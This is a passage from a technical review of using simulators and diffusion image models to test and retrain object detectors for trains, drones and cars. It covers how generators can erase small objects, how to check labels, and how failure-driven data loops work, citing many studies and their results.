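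A simulator can supply exact maps to guide the image model. A depth map fixes the shapes of objects but leaves out flat details such as road markings. A segmentation map fixes the class of each region. An edge map fixes outlines, but Alexandrescu and colleagues found that poles and trees can look much like rails in edge maps.

### How much the model may change

The strength setting determines how much noise the software adds to the render before it starts removing noise. A strength of 0 returns the render unchanged, and a strength of 1 starts from almost pure noise. The image keeps its rendered look if the strength is too low, and objects move, disappear or newly appear if it is too high. For road scenes, *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a noise level of 50 per cent for one of its methods, because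 higher levels risked changing the road.

A strength that suits the background can still be too high for a small object. Malizia, Enting and colleagues (2026) studied this with landmines in grass in *Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label*. They placed 3D models of two types of mine in a simple virtual meadow and redrew the renders with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) at a strength of 0.42. They then used a mask to copy the rendered mines back into the redrawn image, leaving any grass in front of the mines in place. The setting α controls how much of the redrawn mine remains, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

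For each setting, the group trained a YOLOv11 detector on 1,000 images and tested it on 4,436 real photographs. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Training images | F1 on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Renders without diffusion | 0.19 |
| Redrawn, α = 0 | 0.44 |
| Redrawn, α = 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Redrawn, α = 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Redrawn, α = 1 | 0.47 |
| Real photographs from another site | 0.39 |

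Without the mask, the diffusion model turned mines into shapes that resembled vegetation, most completely where grass already hid part of them, but the labels still marked a mine. Detectors tested on generated images of the same kind as their training images almost always reached an AP50 of at least 0.99. With α at 1, they reached only 0.84 to 0.87, as one would expect if some labeled boxes no longer contained a mine.

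The comparison with real photographs favours the generated images, because the group adapted SDXL to a few unlabelled photographs of the test site. The results also concern training. In a test, α = 0 guarantees that the mine is there, but the detector then has to find a rendered object in photographic surroundings, and the mismatch could make the object easier or harder to detect.

### Why small objects vanish

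Stable Diffusion compresses an image eightfold in each direction, so one cell of its grid covers 8 by 8 pixels. The person 551 metres from the train camera is about 12 pixels tall and less than 4 wide, or about 1.5 cells tall and less than half a cell wide. Some newer video models compress sixteenfold. The table applies both factors to the people in the earlier examples, at a focal length of 4,000 pixels.

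| Situation | Pixels | Cells, eightfold | Cells, sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 551 m, person standing | 12 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Train, 1,411 m, person standing | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Drone looking down from 100 m, person standing | 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Drone looking down from 50 m, person standing | 40 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Drone looking down from 100 m, person lying | 68 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

Noise affects small objects more because they cover fewer cells, so less of the noise averages out. Suppose an object differs from its surroundings by 1 unit in every cell. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, this difference shrinks to 0.71, and the noise in each cell is also 0.71. Averaging over the 100 cells of a van reduces the noise to 0.07, a tenth of the difference. If a person covers only one cell, the noise stays as large as the difference, so the network has little evidence of the person and may well replace them with more gravel.

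Guides do not fully solve the problem, because the software usually reduces them to the same coarse grid. Malizia and colleagues note that even a blade of grass in front of an object is too thin for this grid, so they built such cover into the 3D scene. Shrinking the image to fit the model leaves objects covering even fewer grid cells. *ContRail* reduces pictures from 1,080 to 512 pixels across, which would leave the 12-pixel person with about 6 pixels, or 0.7 cells.

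An engineer can instead cut out the region around a small object and enlarge it before enhancement. At four times the original size, the person is 48 pixels tall and covers 6 cells. *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method for people seen from drones. The first stage gives the whole synthetic image the colours and light of real drone photographs. The second doubles the resolution and redraws only the people. The third uses CLIP, a network that compares images and text, to remove people who don't look like those in real photographs, along with their labels.

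The group trained YOLOv11 detectors on 500 synthetic images and 20 real ones, then tested them on four collections of real drone photographs. These are the AP50 scores in per cent:

| Synthetic images | Okutama-Action | Semantic Drone | VisDrone | Manipal-UAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.6 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 47.8 |
| First stage only | 30.3 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 51.4 |
| All three stages | 68.2 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 53.8 |

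Changing the whole image without repairing the people lowered the score on three of the four collections, and more than halved it on Okutama-Action. Li and colleagues also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average features of two sets of images, to measure how far the synthetic images were from real ones. The first stage cut the FID of whole images from 320 to 235, but the FID of the areas around people rose slightly, from 104 to 107. So an image can look more realistic overall while the people in it, who matter most to the detector, look worse.

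The third stage is less suitable for testing because it removes people who look unusual. Some of them may be generator errors, but others may be people in rare postures or clothing, whom a test should include.

### Checking that the objects are still there

The simplest automatic check runs a segmentation network on the image before and after enhancement and compares the results. Baresi and colleagues compared the segmented road and rejected an image if the similarity score was below 0.9. They then asked people whether the road had the same shape in 108 pairs of images, and at least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer for 87 of them. The check had accepted 51 of these 87 pairs, including 3 in which participants said the road's shape had changed. It had also rejected 16 pairs in which they said the shape was the same.

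The paper reports an error of 3 per cent of all 87 pairs. It is more useful for a tester to know that the check missed 3 of the 23 invalid images, or 13 per cent, and that about 6 per cent of the images it accepted were invalid.

An IoU threshold for a whole class can miss the disappearance of a small object. If one person near the camera fills 3,000 pixels and another far away fills 44, the IoU for people is still 0.99 after the distant one has vanished. The check therefore has to compare each object separately, using an enlarged crop. It should also be independent of the detector under test, because otherwise it can discard real failures, as DESIGNATE's filter might.

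General vision-language models can also be used to judge whether edited images look real. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used three of them to assess fog, rain, snow and night added to 40 clear photographs taken from a car. Each model was given the original and the edited image, and accepted the edit only if the weather was convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

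| Editing method | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 86% |
| Flux Kontext | 63% |
| Best conventional filter | 26% |

When the filters failed, it was almost always because their weather looked artificial. The judges' most common reason for rejecting an image by Qwen or GPT-Image-1 was that the model had altered the scene. This was the sole reason in about 10 per cent of all judgements on GPT-Image-1 and 3 to 4 per cent of those on Qwen. An altered scene is the more serious fault in a detector test because it can make the bounding boxes wrong, while artificial-looking fog leaves them correct.

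The judges disagreed, with Claude Sonnet 4 accepting 76 per cent of the edited images and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44 per cent. The judges also rejected some real photographs of rain and snow, perhaps because the weather in them was mild. Ruck and colleagues recommend using the judges' verdicts to rank methods. They have not yet compared these verdicts with people's. A judge that looks at a whole street scene may also fail to notice that a person 12 pixels tall is missing.

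Human review is slower, but a reviewer does not have to look at everything. The reviewer can draw the simulator's boxes on the enhanced image, enlarge each one and check whether the object is still inside. If time is short, the reviewer should start with the recorded misses and a random sample of the passes. Passes need checking because a generator can also make a test too easy, for example by drawing a dim figure more clearly.

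### Edited railway scenes

Siemens tried generative editing on railway images in *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*. The aim was to check, with few test photographs, whether a network met an ODD that included several kinds of light and weather. The group trained a GAN on RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 views from trains and trams with a class label for every pixel. The generator receives the class map, which fixes the layout, and a short list of numbers describing the style of each class.

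The researchers sorted these styles into ten groups, which produced recognisable conditions such as a cloudy, sunny or night sky. To turn day into night, they replaced the style of the sky and generated the image again. For snow, they had to replace the styles of all classes. They could also move gradually from one style to another to show the same scene growing darker.

The network under test does segmentation. The group edited all 1,360 test images into each condition and measured the pixel-level IoU:

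| Class | Original | Cloudy | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Cars | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Vehicles on the rails | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Rail tracks | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The score for people fell by 0.30 at night, but it also fell by 0.12 in cloudy scenes and 0.14 in sunny ones, which should not be hard for the network. The most likely cause of these smaller drops is the GAN, which drew rails, plants and sky well but often distorted people, cars and buildings. If redrawing alone lowers the score by about 0.13, it could account for more than two fifths of the loss at night.

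Individual scenes support the same conclusion. As one image darkened, the network stopped detecting a vehicle on the track ahead, but the vehicle had also begun to look unnatural. In other images, the network suddenly mistook railway tracks for tram tracks although the rails had hardly changed. These errors are better evidence of a weakness, since a reliable network should not switch classes over a difference that people barely notice. The group recommends that a person inspect such cases one by one.

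*ContRail* uses diffusion on the same photographs. Alexandrescu and colleagues trained a ControlNet on 6,800 RailSem19 images. They guided it with a segmentation map and an edge map, stored in different colour channels of one image so that they needed only one model. Without a text prompt, the FID was 22.9 with the segmentation map alone, 27.7 with edges alone and 16.5 with the best combination of the two.

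The group thought the images made from the segmentation map and an automatic caption looked best, although their FID of 20.5 was not the lowest. RailSem19 contains blurred and dark photographs, so generated images can score well by being just as blurred or dark. Early versions produced doubled and splintered rails, which became rarer with more training. Traffic lights remained less convincing, probably because the photographs contain few of them.

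To measure how useful the synthetic images were, Alexandrescu and colleagues trained a network to mark rails and tested it on 500 real photographs. It reached a mean IoU of 78.5 per cent after training on 3,000 real images, 78.3 after training on 3,000 synthetic ones and 80.2 after training on both. The synthetic rails were evidently good enough to learn from. But rails are long, and a wrong detail changes few of their pixels, so the result is only weak evidence that synthetic images would help a network detect a distant person. They leave object detection to future work.

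### Rendered vehicles and driving simulators

From April to August 2025, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas used an object detector to test enhancement. The team built two versions of a city street in Unreal Engine, one with models and lighting by professional 3D artists and one with simple models a beginner might make. A script placed vehicles in parking spots at random, varied the camera angle and produced a mask for each vehicle. SDXL then changed the weather and light, while ControlNets preserved the street layout and the position and shape of the vehicles.

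A YOLOv11 detector trained on ordinary photographs detected the simulated vehicles with 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.8 per cent for vehicles in a set of real images. This suggests the simulated vehicles were about as recognisable as real ones, but the detector could still fail in different situations on the two sets, since these figures are averages. The project summary gives no score for the renders before enhancement, so the contribution of SDXL is unknown.

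The team then trained detectors on the simulated images and tested them on the real ones. Accuracy was 18.6 per cent with the professional street and 14.6 per cent with the simple one. SwRI traced the problem to compression of the mask files and expects a different file format to improve the labels. In a mask, a pixel's colour identifies the object it belongs to. Lossy compression blends neighbouring colours, so the exported labels were wrong even though the simulator had the correct positions. A tester can catch such an error by drawing a few hundred of the labelled boxes on their images before any test.

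Baresi and colleagues put a diffusion model inside a running simulator, so that a car's software steers using the enhanced images while the simulator computes the physics. They compared three ways of creating a new condition such as autumn, desert or night. Instruction editing redraws the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road's pixels, which the simulator can identify exactly, and redraws the rest. The third method, inpainting with refinement, then adds noise to the whole image and removes it, using an edge map as a guide, so that the road blends in.

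The segmentation check rejected 48 per cent of the images from instruction editing, 12 per cent from refined inpainting and less than 1 per cent from plain inpainting. Diffusion was slow, taking 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could differ sharply. The group therefore trained a CycleGAN for each condition and method to imitate the diffusion model's output. The CycleGANs took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by only 2 per cent.

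Four lane-keeping systems drove under nine conditions with each method, which makes 108 runs. They left the lane or hit something 600 times in total, about 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions, although this compares totals and not failures per run. The failures were unevenly distributed:

| Method | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 36 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 36 | 97 |
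| Refined inpainting | 36 | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which produced the images people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that these images may have misled the driving systems. The 189 failures from the two inpainting methods are better evidence, because people found those images more realistic and few of the images failed the check.

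In a smaller trial with CARLA, a system that also used a laser scanner ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. It had done neither in the unedited simulator. For these tests, the check also covered people, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. But a segmentation map shows that a traffic light is there, not whether it is still red, so someone has to look at the images before attributing a failure to the driving system.

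### Image and video models of 2026

Newer models can edit an image from a text command without a separate guide. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (Pasios, 2026) compared one of them, FLUX.2 Klein, with REGEN, a fast translation network trained to make simulator images look like a particular set of real street photographs. The comparison used images of a virtual street and 456 drone views from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Pasios prompted FLUX.2 to preserve the position of every object.

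For the drone views, the distance to real photographs, measured with a relative of FID, fell from 6.3 to 5.7 after FLUX.2, to 4.7 after REGEN and to 4.0 after both in turn. But the real photographs were taken from a car, so the lower distance may partly reflect a closer match to the colours of that particular street collection. To check the labels, Pasios ran a YOLO26 detector on the drone views. Its AP50 was 48.2 per cent before enhancement and 49.1 or 47.7 after it, depending on the target photographs. The stable average makes widespread damage unlikely, but the detector could have stopped detecting some vehicles and started detecting others.

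Testing the detector of a moving train or drone requires video that stays consistent from frame to frame. If a person's outline flickers because the generator redraws it each time, the detector may lose the person because of the flicker rather than anything in the scene. *DiffusionHarmonizer* (Zhang, Tóthová and colleagues, 2026) converts a multi-step image model into a single-step one that takes earlier frames into account. The resulting model runs alongside a simulator on one graphics card. It is meant to repair scenes reconstructed from recordings and to make inserted objects fit in, which the virtual cows in real railway footage did not.

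NVIDIA's Cosmos models start from a simulator's output. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes Cosmos-Transfer2.5, which accepts edges, blurred video, segmentation maps and depth maps as guides, alone or together. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) gives an example for warehouse robots in which the segmentation map has a weight of 1.0, the edge map 0.4 and the blurred image 0.1. With these settings, the layout dominates and the render's colours have little influence. Each generated frame replaces exactly one simulated frame, which keeps the labels aligned in time.

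The latest version works while the simulation is running. According to *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (November 2026), the simulator computes the positions of all objects, and the model turns one guide, such as a depth map, into realistic video, four frames at a time. The robot or vehicle reacts to these frames, and the simulation advances. NVIDIA says that the loop's usefulness for testing still needs separate validation.

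This model is worse for distant people than the earlier one. It compresses images sixteenfold in each direction, and most of its published test videos are 832 pixels wide. If an engineer shrinks a railway image from 2,464 pixels to that width, the 12-pixel person becomes 4 pixels tall, a quarter of the height of a cell. The model may suit a robot that handles boxes at arm's length, but a test of long-range obstacle detection would need enlarged crops or a mask that restores the person.

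### Real weakness or artefact

Even rare artefacts can make up most of the apparent failures when the detector is good. Suppose a tester enhances 1,000 images with one person each, and the generator erases the person in 30. If the detector misses 2 per cent of the remaining 970 people, the oracle records 30 false misses and about 19 real ones, so three fifths of the apparent failures are artefacts. If the detector misses 20 per cent, the share of artefacts falls to 13 per cent. A search algorithm increases the share further because it favours any scene with a bad score.

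Generators can also add objects. Malizia and colleagues cite a project on mushroom detection in which the diffusion model sometimes drew extra, unlabeled mushrooms. If a detector correctly found such an object in a test, the detection would be counted as a false alarm.

Testers can measure the effect of redrawing itself by having the model redraw images in the condition they already show. If redrawing clear noon scenes as clear noon raises the detector's miss rate from 2 to 5 per cent, redrawing alone adds 3 percentage points, and a similar rise in scenes redrawn with fog is not evidence that the detector does worse in fog. Redrawing each scene several times with different random noise also helps, because a miss in nine out of ten versions is more likely to come from the scene than a miss in only one. This does not work for very small people, whom the model may erase every time, so the tester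 still has to enlarge the area inside the person's bounding box and check that the person is still there.

Rare objects need extra care. Song and colleagues list poor performance on underrepresented data among the common limitations of generative models, and tests of obstacle detection consist largely of rare objects. A model trained on millions of cars and hardly any fallen trees on railway tracks may turn the tree into something more common.

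A text prompt such as "dense fog" does not specify a visibility in metres. Ruck and colleagues suspect that generated weather may be more extreme than most real weather. A detector might then fail in fog that lies outside its ODD, and the tester could not tell this from the prompt. It is safer to render the fog in the 3D scene, where its density is known, and to use the generator at low strength for textures and light only. The tester can then compare three versions of each scene: the clear render, the foggy render and the enhanced foggy render. If the detector finds the person in the clear render but misses them in the other two, fog is the likely cause. If it misses them only after enhancement, the generator is the first thing to check. Only a comparison with real images can show whether the added realism also makes virtual tests better at predicting real failures.

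## Feedback loops that use each failure to refine the scenes

When a detector fails in a virtual scene, engineers can vary the scene to find the cause. If the scene itself is wrong, for example because the obstacle floats above the track, they can correct the way they build scenes. If the detector is at fault, they can train it on more images of the condition in which it failed and then test it again. A genetic search also uses earlier results, but only to find more failures, not to change the detector or the way scenes are built.

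### One car detected as three

Fremont and colleagues used their language Scenic to look for the cause of a single failure. Their car detector, trained on 4,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, had reported three cars in a scene with only one, seen from behind at a slight angle. They wrote nine variations of the scene, each varying some properties and fixing the rest, and rendered 150 images of each.

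The detector found the car in nearly every image, so almost all its errors were extra boxes. Since each image contained one car, the precision determines the average number of extra boxes per image. A precision of 50 per cent, for example, means about one.

| What varied | Precision | Extra boxes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original image) | 33.3% | 2.0 |
| Background | 50.5% | 1.0 |
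| Position, but close to the camera and at the same angle | 52.4% | 0.9 |
| Position, but close to the camera | 53.1% | 0.9 |
| Car model, close to the camera | 58.6% | 0.7 |
| Position at any distance, same angle | 58.9% | 0.7 |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% | 0.6 |
| Small changes in position and direction | 62.8% | 0.6 |
| Position at any distance and angle | 67.5% | 0.5 |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% | 0.2 |

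Changing the car's model and colour raised precision the most, and changing the background raised it the least. Precision also rose when the car could be farther away or at a different angle. Among cars close to the camera, the car's model made little difference. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure.

The effects are not additive. With a new model and colour, precision was 80.3 per cent against the original background but 61.3 per cent when the background varied too. The original location may therefore have been easier than most for other cars, and the failure may have depended on this car in this position.

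*Scenic*'s variations were chosen by hand in three rounds. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) instead proposes a fractional factorial design, which varies many properties at once in few images. Seven properties with two values each have 128 combinations, but eight well-chosen ones are enough to estimate each property's effect if the effects mostly add up. Eight images cannot separate the effect of one property from the joint effect of certain pairs of others, so a failure like the one above would need a larger design.

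Fremont and colleagues then retrained the detector, replacing 400 of the 4,000 training images so that any improvement could not come from a larger training set. They tested it on 400 general scenes from the game.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
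| Cars close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training on copies of the failed image made the detector worse, probably because it adapted too closely to one scene. Images generated from a broad condition, any car close to the camera, helped more than those generated from a narrower one. Engineers should therefore generate training images from a general description of the conditions in which the detector fails. Recall fell slightly in all three cases.

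### Correcting scenes with the help of real photographs

A virtual scene can contain mistakes that its builders overlook. Dergachov and Aizatskyi (2026), in *Synthetic data for deep learning in object detection tasks*, used real photographs to find them. They trained a small YOLOv8 car detector only on drone views rendered in the Unity game engine, then tested it on real drone photographs from the VisDrone collection. They studied its errors, changed the scenes and repeated the process.

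In the first round, the AP50 was 0.237, compared with 0.672 for a detector trained on real photographs. The virtual camera had pointed straight down too often, and the virtual cars were mostly white, black, red or blue, while many real ones were grey or dark brown. In the second round, after the pair added more camera angles, colours, car parks and trees, the AP50 rose to 0.402. This round also exposed a mismatch in the labels, because Unity's boxes covered only the visible part of a car, while VisDrone's covered the whole car. A third round, with four redesigned scenes and more car models, reached 0.492.

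Each round brought a smaller gain and took more work than the last. Beyond about 700 to 1,000 images per location, new images improved the detector only if they showed other places or camera angles.

### Diagnosing gaps in railway images

*RailSyn*, published in August 2026, looks for weaknesses in a collection of railway images before training any detector on it. The images show foreign objects on or near the track, and few such photographs exist. A program called the Inspector uses a vision-language model to turn each real photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar photographs have similar lists. It then gives each photograph a radius based on the distance between its list and that of a neighbouring photograph. The radius is small where the collection has many similar photographs and large where it has few.

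For points between the photographs, a statistical model estimates the logarithm of the radius, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. From these the Inspector calculates two radii:

inner radius = exp(μ − τσ), outer radius = exp(μ + τσ)

The setting τ determines how far apart the inner and outer radii are. The photographs represent the area within the inner radius well. The shell between the two radii is a possible gap, where real scenes might lie but the photographs are not enough to tell whether they do. The Inspector ranks these shells by size.

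The researchers then looked at existing synthetic images near the largest gaps. They found backgrounds that hardly resembled a railway, objects in implausible positions relative to the track, and objects with unnaturally sharp outlines. The program only located the gaps, so the researchers had to identify these faults themselves.

RailSyn's generator has one stage for each fault. Small add-on networks, trained on railway scenes and foreign objects, make the backgrounds and objects look right. A model that handles images and text then plans the object's position and tilt, and whether it touches a rail, sleeper, ballast or overhead wire. Finally, a guide image similar to ControlNet's helps blend the object into its surroundings. The planned box becomes the label, so engineers still have to check that the generator has drawn the object inside it.

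### Placing obstacles under physical constraints

Hao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RailGen*, a related project by several of the same researchers, describe the placement step in more detail. For each candidate box b, their program calculates a score:

score(b) = R(b) + λ·[α₁·contact(b) + α₂·gravity(b) + α₃·perspective(b)]

R measures how well the box suits the appearance of the background. The contact term requires heavy objects, such as stones, to rest on the trackbed, while a balloon or plastic bag may hang from a wire. The gravity term penalises positions that gravity rules out, and the perspective term checks that the object's size fits the track at that distance. The weights λ and α set the importance of each part, and the program picks the box with the highest score. Because the parts are added, a box that suits the background very well could still get the highest score despite breaking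 a physical rule, whereas a hard requirement, as in Scenic, would exclude it.

The method produces much smaller obstacles than general image generators do. In images of 768 by 768 pixels, its objects cover about 199 pixels on average, or roughly 14 by 14, compared with 2,245 for FLUX and 3,262 for Nano Banana. Railway detectors must be trained on small objects, but many of these still look wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, used as a judge, rated their plausibility 4.3 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for real photographs.

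Both projects trained detectors on 398 real photographs, with and without generated images, and tested them on 102 others. The table shows the mean AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 for some of the detectors. The RailSyn rows are for 500 generated images.

| Generated images | Detector | Real photographs only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RailSyn | DEIM | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| RailSyn | YOLO26 | 45.0% | 49.3% |
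| RailSyn | YOLO12 | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| RailSyn | YOLO13 | 35.2% | 35.5% |
| RailGen | DEIM | 38.9% | 44.7% |
| RailGen | DEIMv2 | 37.1% | 44.3% |
| RailGen | YOLO-Master | 28.1% | 27.0% |

*RailSyn* reports an average gain of 3.0 points over nine detectors and a maximum of 4.9. For each detector, these figures use whichever of five amounts of generated data scored best on the same 102 photographs used to measure the gain. If every detector gets all 500 generated images, the average gain is 2.2 points and the maximum is 4.3. YOLO12 gained 4.9 points with 100 generated images but lost 1.6 with 400, which suggests that chance strongly affects the results of such a small test.

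In a control experiment, adding 500 everyday photographs unrelated to railways raised DEIM's AP50 from 72.0 to 76.4 per cent, nearly as much as RailSyn's images, which raised it to 77.1. Much of DEIM's gain from RailSyn may therefore have nothing to do with the diagnosed gaps. There is stronger evidence that targeting those gaps helped YOLO11, whose AP50 fell from 62.6 to 58.6 with the unrelated photographs but rose to 67.3 with RailSyn's images.

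The results of the two projects cannot be compared directly. With real photographs alone, DEIM scored 46.2 in one and 38.9 in the other, a difference larger than DEIM's gain in either project. Neither project uses a detector's failures to decide what to generate next, although Hao and colleagues name this as future work.

### Finding weak scene types in generated aerial images

Panev and colleagues start from a detector's failures. They study detectors that find vehicles in photographs taken from straight above, and use images generated from text instead of a 3D scene. They describe each image by scene type, season, weather, and the number, type and colour of the vehicles. The nine scene types include urban, industrial, desert and forest.

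A program draws the values at random, with each equally likely. GPT-5 turns them into a prompt, and the image generator Imagen 3 produces the picture. The group had compared six generators and found that the open ones often got the perspective or the size of objects wrong.

Imagen 3 did not always follow the prompt, so Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each image with its scene type, season and weather. A second program matched these labels to the original list, or added a new entry if nothing on it was close enough. Some values were rarer than intended, so the group balanced the set by having Imagen 3 edit existing images, for example by turning summer into winter, and put the results through the same check.

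The editing made scene types, seasons and the presence of vehicles more evenly distributed, but made the distribution of weather almost twice as uneven. Some edits changed nothing, while others failed to remove vehicles or altered the cars along with the weather. Altered cars do less harm here than in enhanced renders, because the group labelled the images only after editing them.

Generated images come without ground truth, so two vision-language models proposed boxes and a person accepted or rejected each one. Of the 53,885 proposed boxes, 31,519 (58.5 per cent) were accepted. Earlier studies cited by Panev and colleagues found that accepting or rejecting a box takes about a second, compared with 26 seconds to draw one. However, if both models miss a vehicle, it gets no box, and a detector that finds it is scored as raising a false alarm.

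The finished set has 5,453 images. The group trained three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet) on each of three collections of real aerial photographs, which gave nine combinations. It called a scene type weak if its AP50 was more than one percentage point below the detector's overall AP50. Urban scenes were weak in all nine combinations, industrial scenes in seven and desert scenes in two. A shortage of training images cannot fully explain the urban result, because urban scenes are among the most common in DOTAv2, one of the three collections.

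The group then added real photographs of weak scene types to the training data. Depending on the detector, these were 2,284 photographs from central Miami, 2,000 from industrial Los Angeles or 2,000 from the desert around Phoenix. The table shows the AP50 before and after.

| Original training data | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTAv2 | 93.8% → 94.7% | 87.2% → 92.3% | 86.3% → 95.9% |
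| LINZ | 87.7% → 95.1% | 92.7% → 95.8% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| UGRC | 80.9% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 95.9% | 81.6% → 95.0% |

The average gain is 6.5 points and the largest is 13.4. Since the retrained detectors reach about 95 per cent, missing labels can't account for much of the original weakness.

However, the paper's table heading indicates that these gains were measured on generated images, and neither the paper nor its supplement gives detector scores on real test photographs. The experiment therefore shows that real photographs of cities help a detector with generated pictures of cities. It does not establish the paper's broader claim that the synthetic results closely match real weaknesses. To establish that, the group would have to compare the AP50 for each scene type on real photographs, for instance from a city it had not used for training.

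### Whether it helps to target the weak condition

Adding images may improve a detector even if they don't show the condition it is weak in, so a fair test compares targeted images with others. For the detectors trained on DOTAv2, Panev and colleagues also tried adding the same number of randomly chosen images from other collections. These lowered the scores of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 for most scene types, while the targeted photographs raised YOLOv8's AP50 in urban scenes by 11.7 points. But the random images came from COCO, which is not made up of aerial photographs, and LINZ, which shows mainly rural and residential areas. Randomly chosen aerial photographs of many scene types would have made a stricter test.

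*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) identifies another problem with such comparisons, which is that targeted images both show the weak condition and are concentrated on a few kinds of scene, unlike random ones. To separate the two effects, a tester could add 2,000 photographs of a scene type on which the detector is not weak, such as forest. The study, which was on finding camouflaged objects, generated extra images like those for which its model's predictions were least certain and found no benefit from the targeting.

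Dergachov and Aizatskyi improved their synthetic-trained detector with 200 real photographs, chosen either at random or because the detector had done worst on them. The random photographs worked better, which counts against simply targeting failures. Very difficult photographs may be unusual in ways that make training on them unhelpful for other images, much like the copies of a single failure in Fremont and colleagues' experiment.

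The broader evidence on synthetic training images is also mixed. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) tested them on six data sets and found no general improvement on images held back from training. Filtering the generated images did not consistently help either.

Other projects report gains from repeated rounds. After each round of training, *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) looks for scenes where a road detector performs poorly and generates images for them. Mean AP rose by 0.9 to 1.8 points between the first and third rounds, depending on the set-up. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to driving models. It starts with equal numbers of scenes for each condition and level of difficulty, then uses the failure rates to decide how many of each to include in the next round.

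In the earlier example, a detector missed 2 per cent of people at 50 metres and 4 per cent at 200 metres in clear air, and 5 and 29 per cent in fog. Quotas proportional to these rates would give 725 of 1,000 new images to distant people in fog and only 50 to near people in clear air. A more cautious tester could divide half the images equally among the four conditions and the other half by failure rate. Distant people in fog would still get 488 images, and every other condition would get at least 150.

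### The data loop of the European railways

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Data Factory* (2022) describes the railways' plan to run such a loop on a large scale. Trains record sensor data as they travel, and stations along the line, called touchpoints, download the recordings wirelessly and pass on only the relevant parts. A data centre stores and labels them, adds simulated data, and trains and tests the detectors.

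The Europe's Rail report *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training* (Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) describes how test failures are meant to guide the creation of new data. If tests show that a detector is weak for a certain class or condition, the project can record more of it or, if it is rare or dangerous, simulate it. So far, the team's experiments have used only real images. Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) now gives developers real German and French recordings along with simulated emergencies and other irregular situations.

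The experiments began with a Faster R-CNN detector trained on everyday photographs. The group fine-tuned one copy on the railway recordings in OSDaR23 and another on RailGoerl24, then tested each on held-out scenes from the same data set. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the AP averaged over the classes rose by about 180 per cent in both cases.

The revised report adds a test on newer recordings from German trains, with much less encouraging results. By the same measure, the copy trained on RailGoerl24 scored only 9 per cent higher than the original detector, and the copy trained on OSDaR23 scored 3 per cent lower. The OSDaR23 copy's AP50 for people fell from 0.617 to 0.437, mainly because it missed more of them. Its AP50 for trains rose from zero to 0.077. Those trains were far away and in the dark, and they looked different from the ones in its training data.

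The test also revealed gaps in the data. Neither the original detector nor the copy trained on RailGoerl24 found either of the two bicycles in the new recordings, but two are too few to judge by. Neumaier and colleagues recommend recording or simulating more bicycles. They also had to leave out the French recordings because these were labelled by different rules.

### Keeping some scene families out of training

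Once a scene has been used for training, it can no longer test how well the detector detects objects in new scenes, because the detector may have learned details of that particular scene, such as the shape of one virtual bush. Changing the fog slightly or moving the person by a metre does not solve this, because the new image is still nearly the same.

Engineers therefore have to hold back whole scene families, meaning all scenes that share a location, a 3D model or another distinctive element. RailGoerl24 was filmed at a single site, so even the scenes kept out of training closely resembled the training scenes. In the Data Factory results, the large gain shrank to 9 per cent on recordings from elsewhere.

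Suppose a team has 10 virtual locations and 8 models of people, which makes 80 combinations, and holds back 2 locations and 2 people. The detector trains on the 48 combinations of the other 8 locations and 6 people. The final test uses the 4 combinations in which both the place and the person are new. The remaining 28, in which only one of the two is new, can help to explain a failure. If the detector finds familiar people in new places but misses new people in familiar places, it has probably learned the individual models too closely. The weak condition, such as fog at 200 metres, has to appear in both training and test to show whether the detector has learned to handle it.

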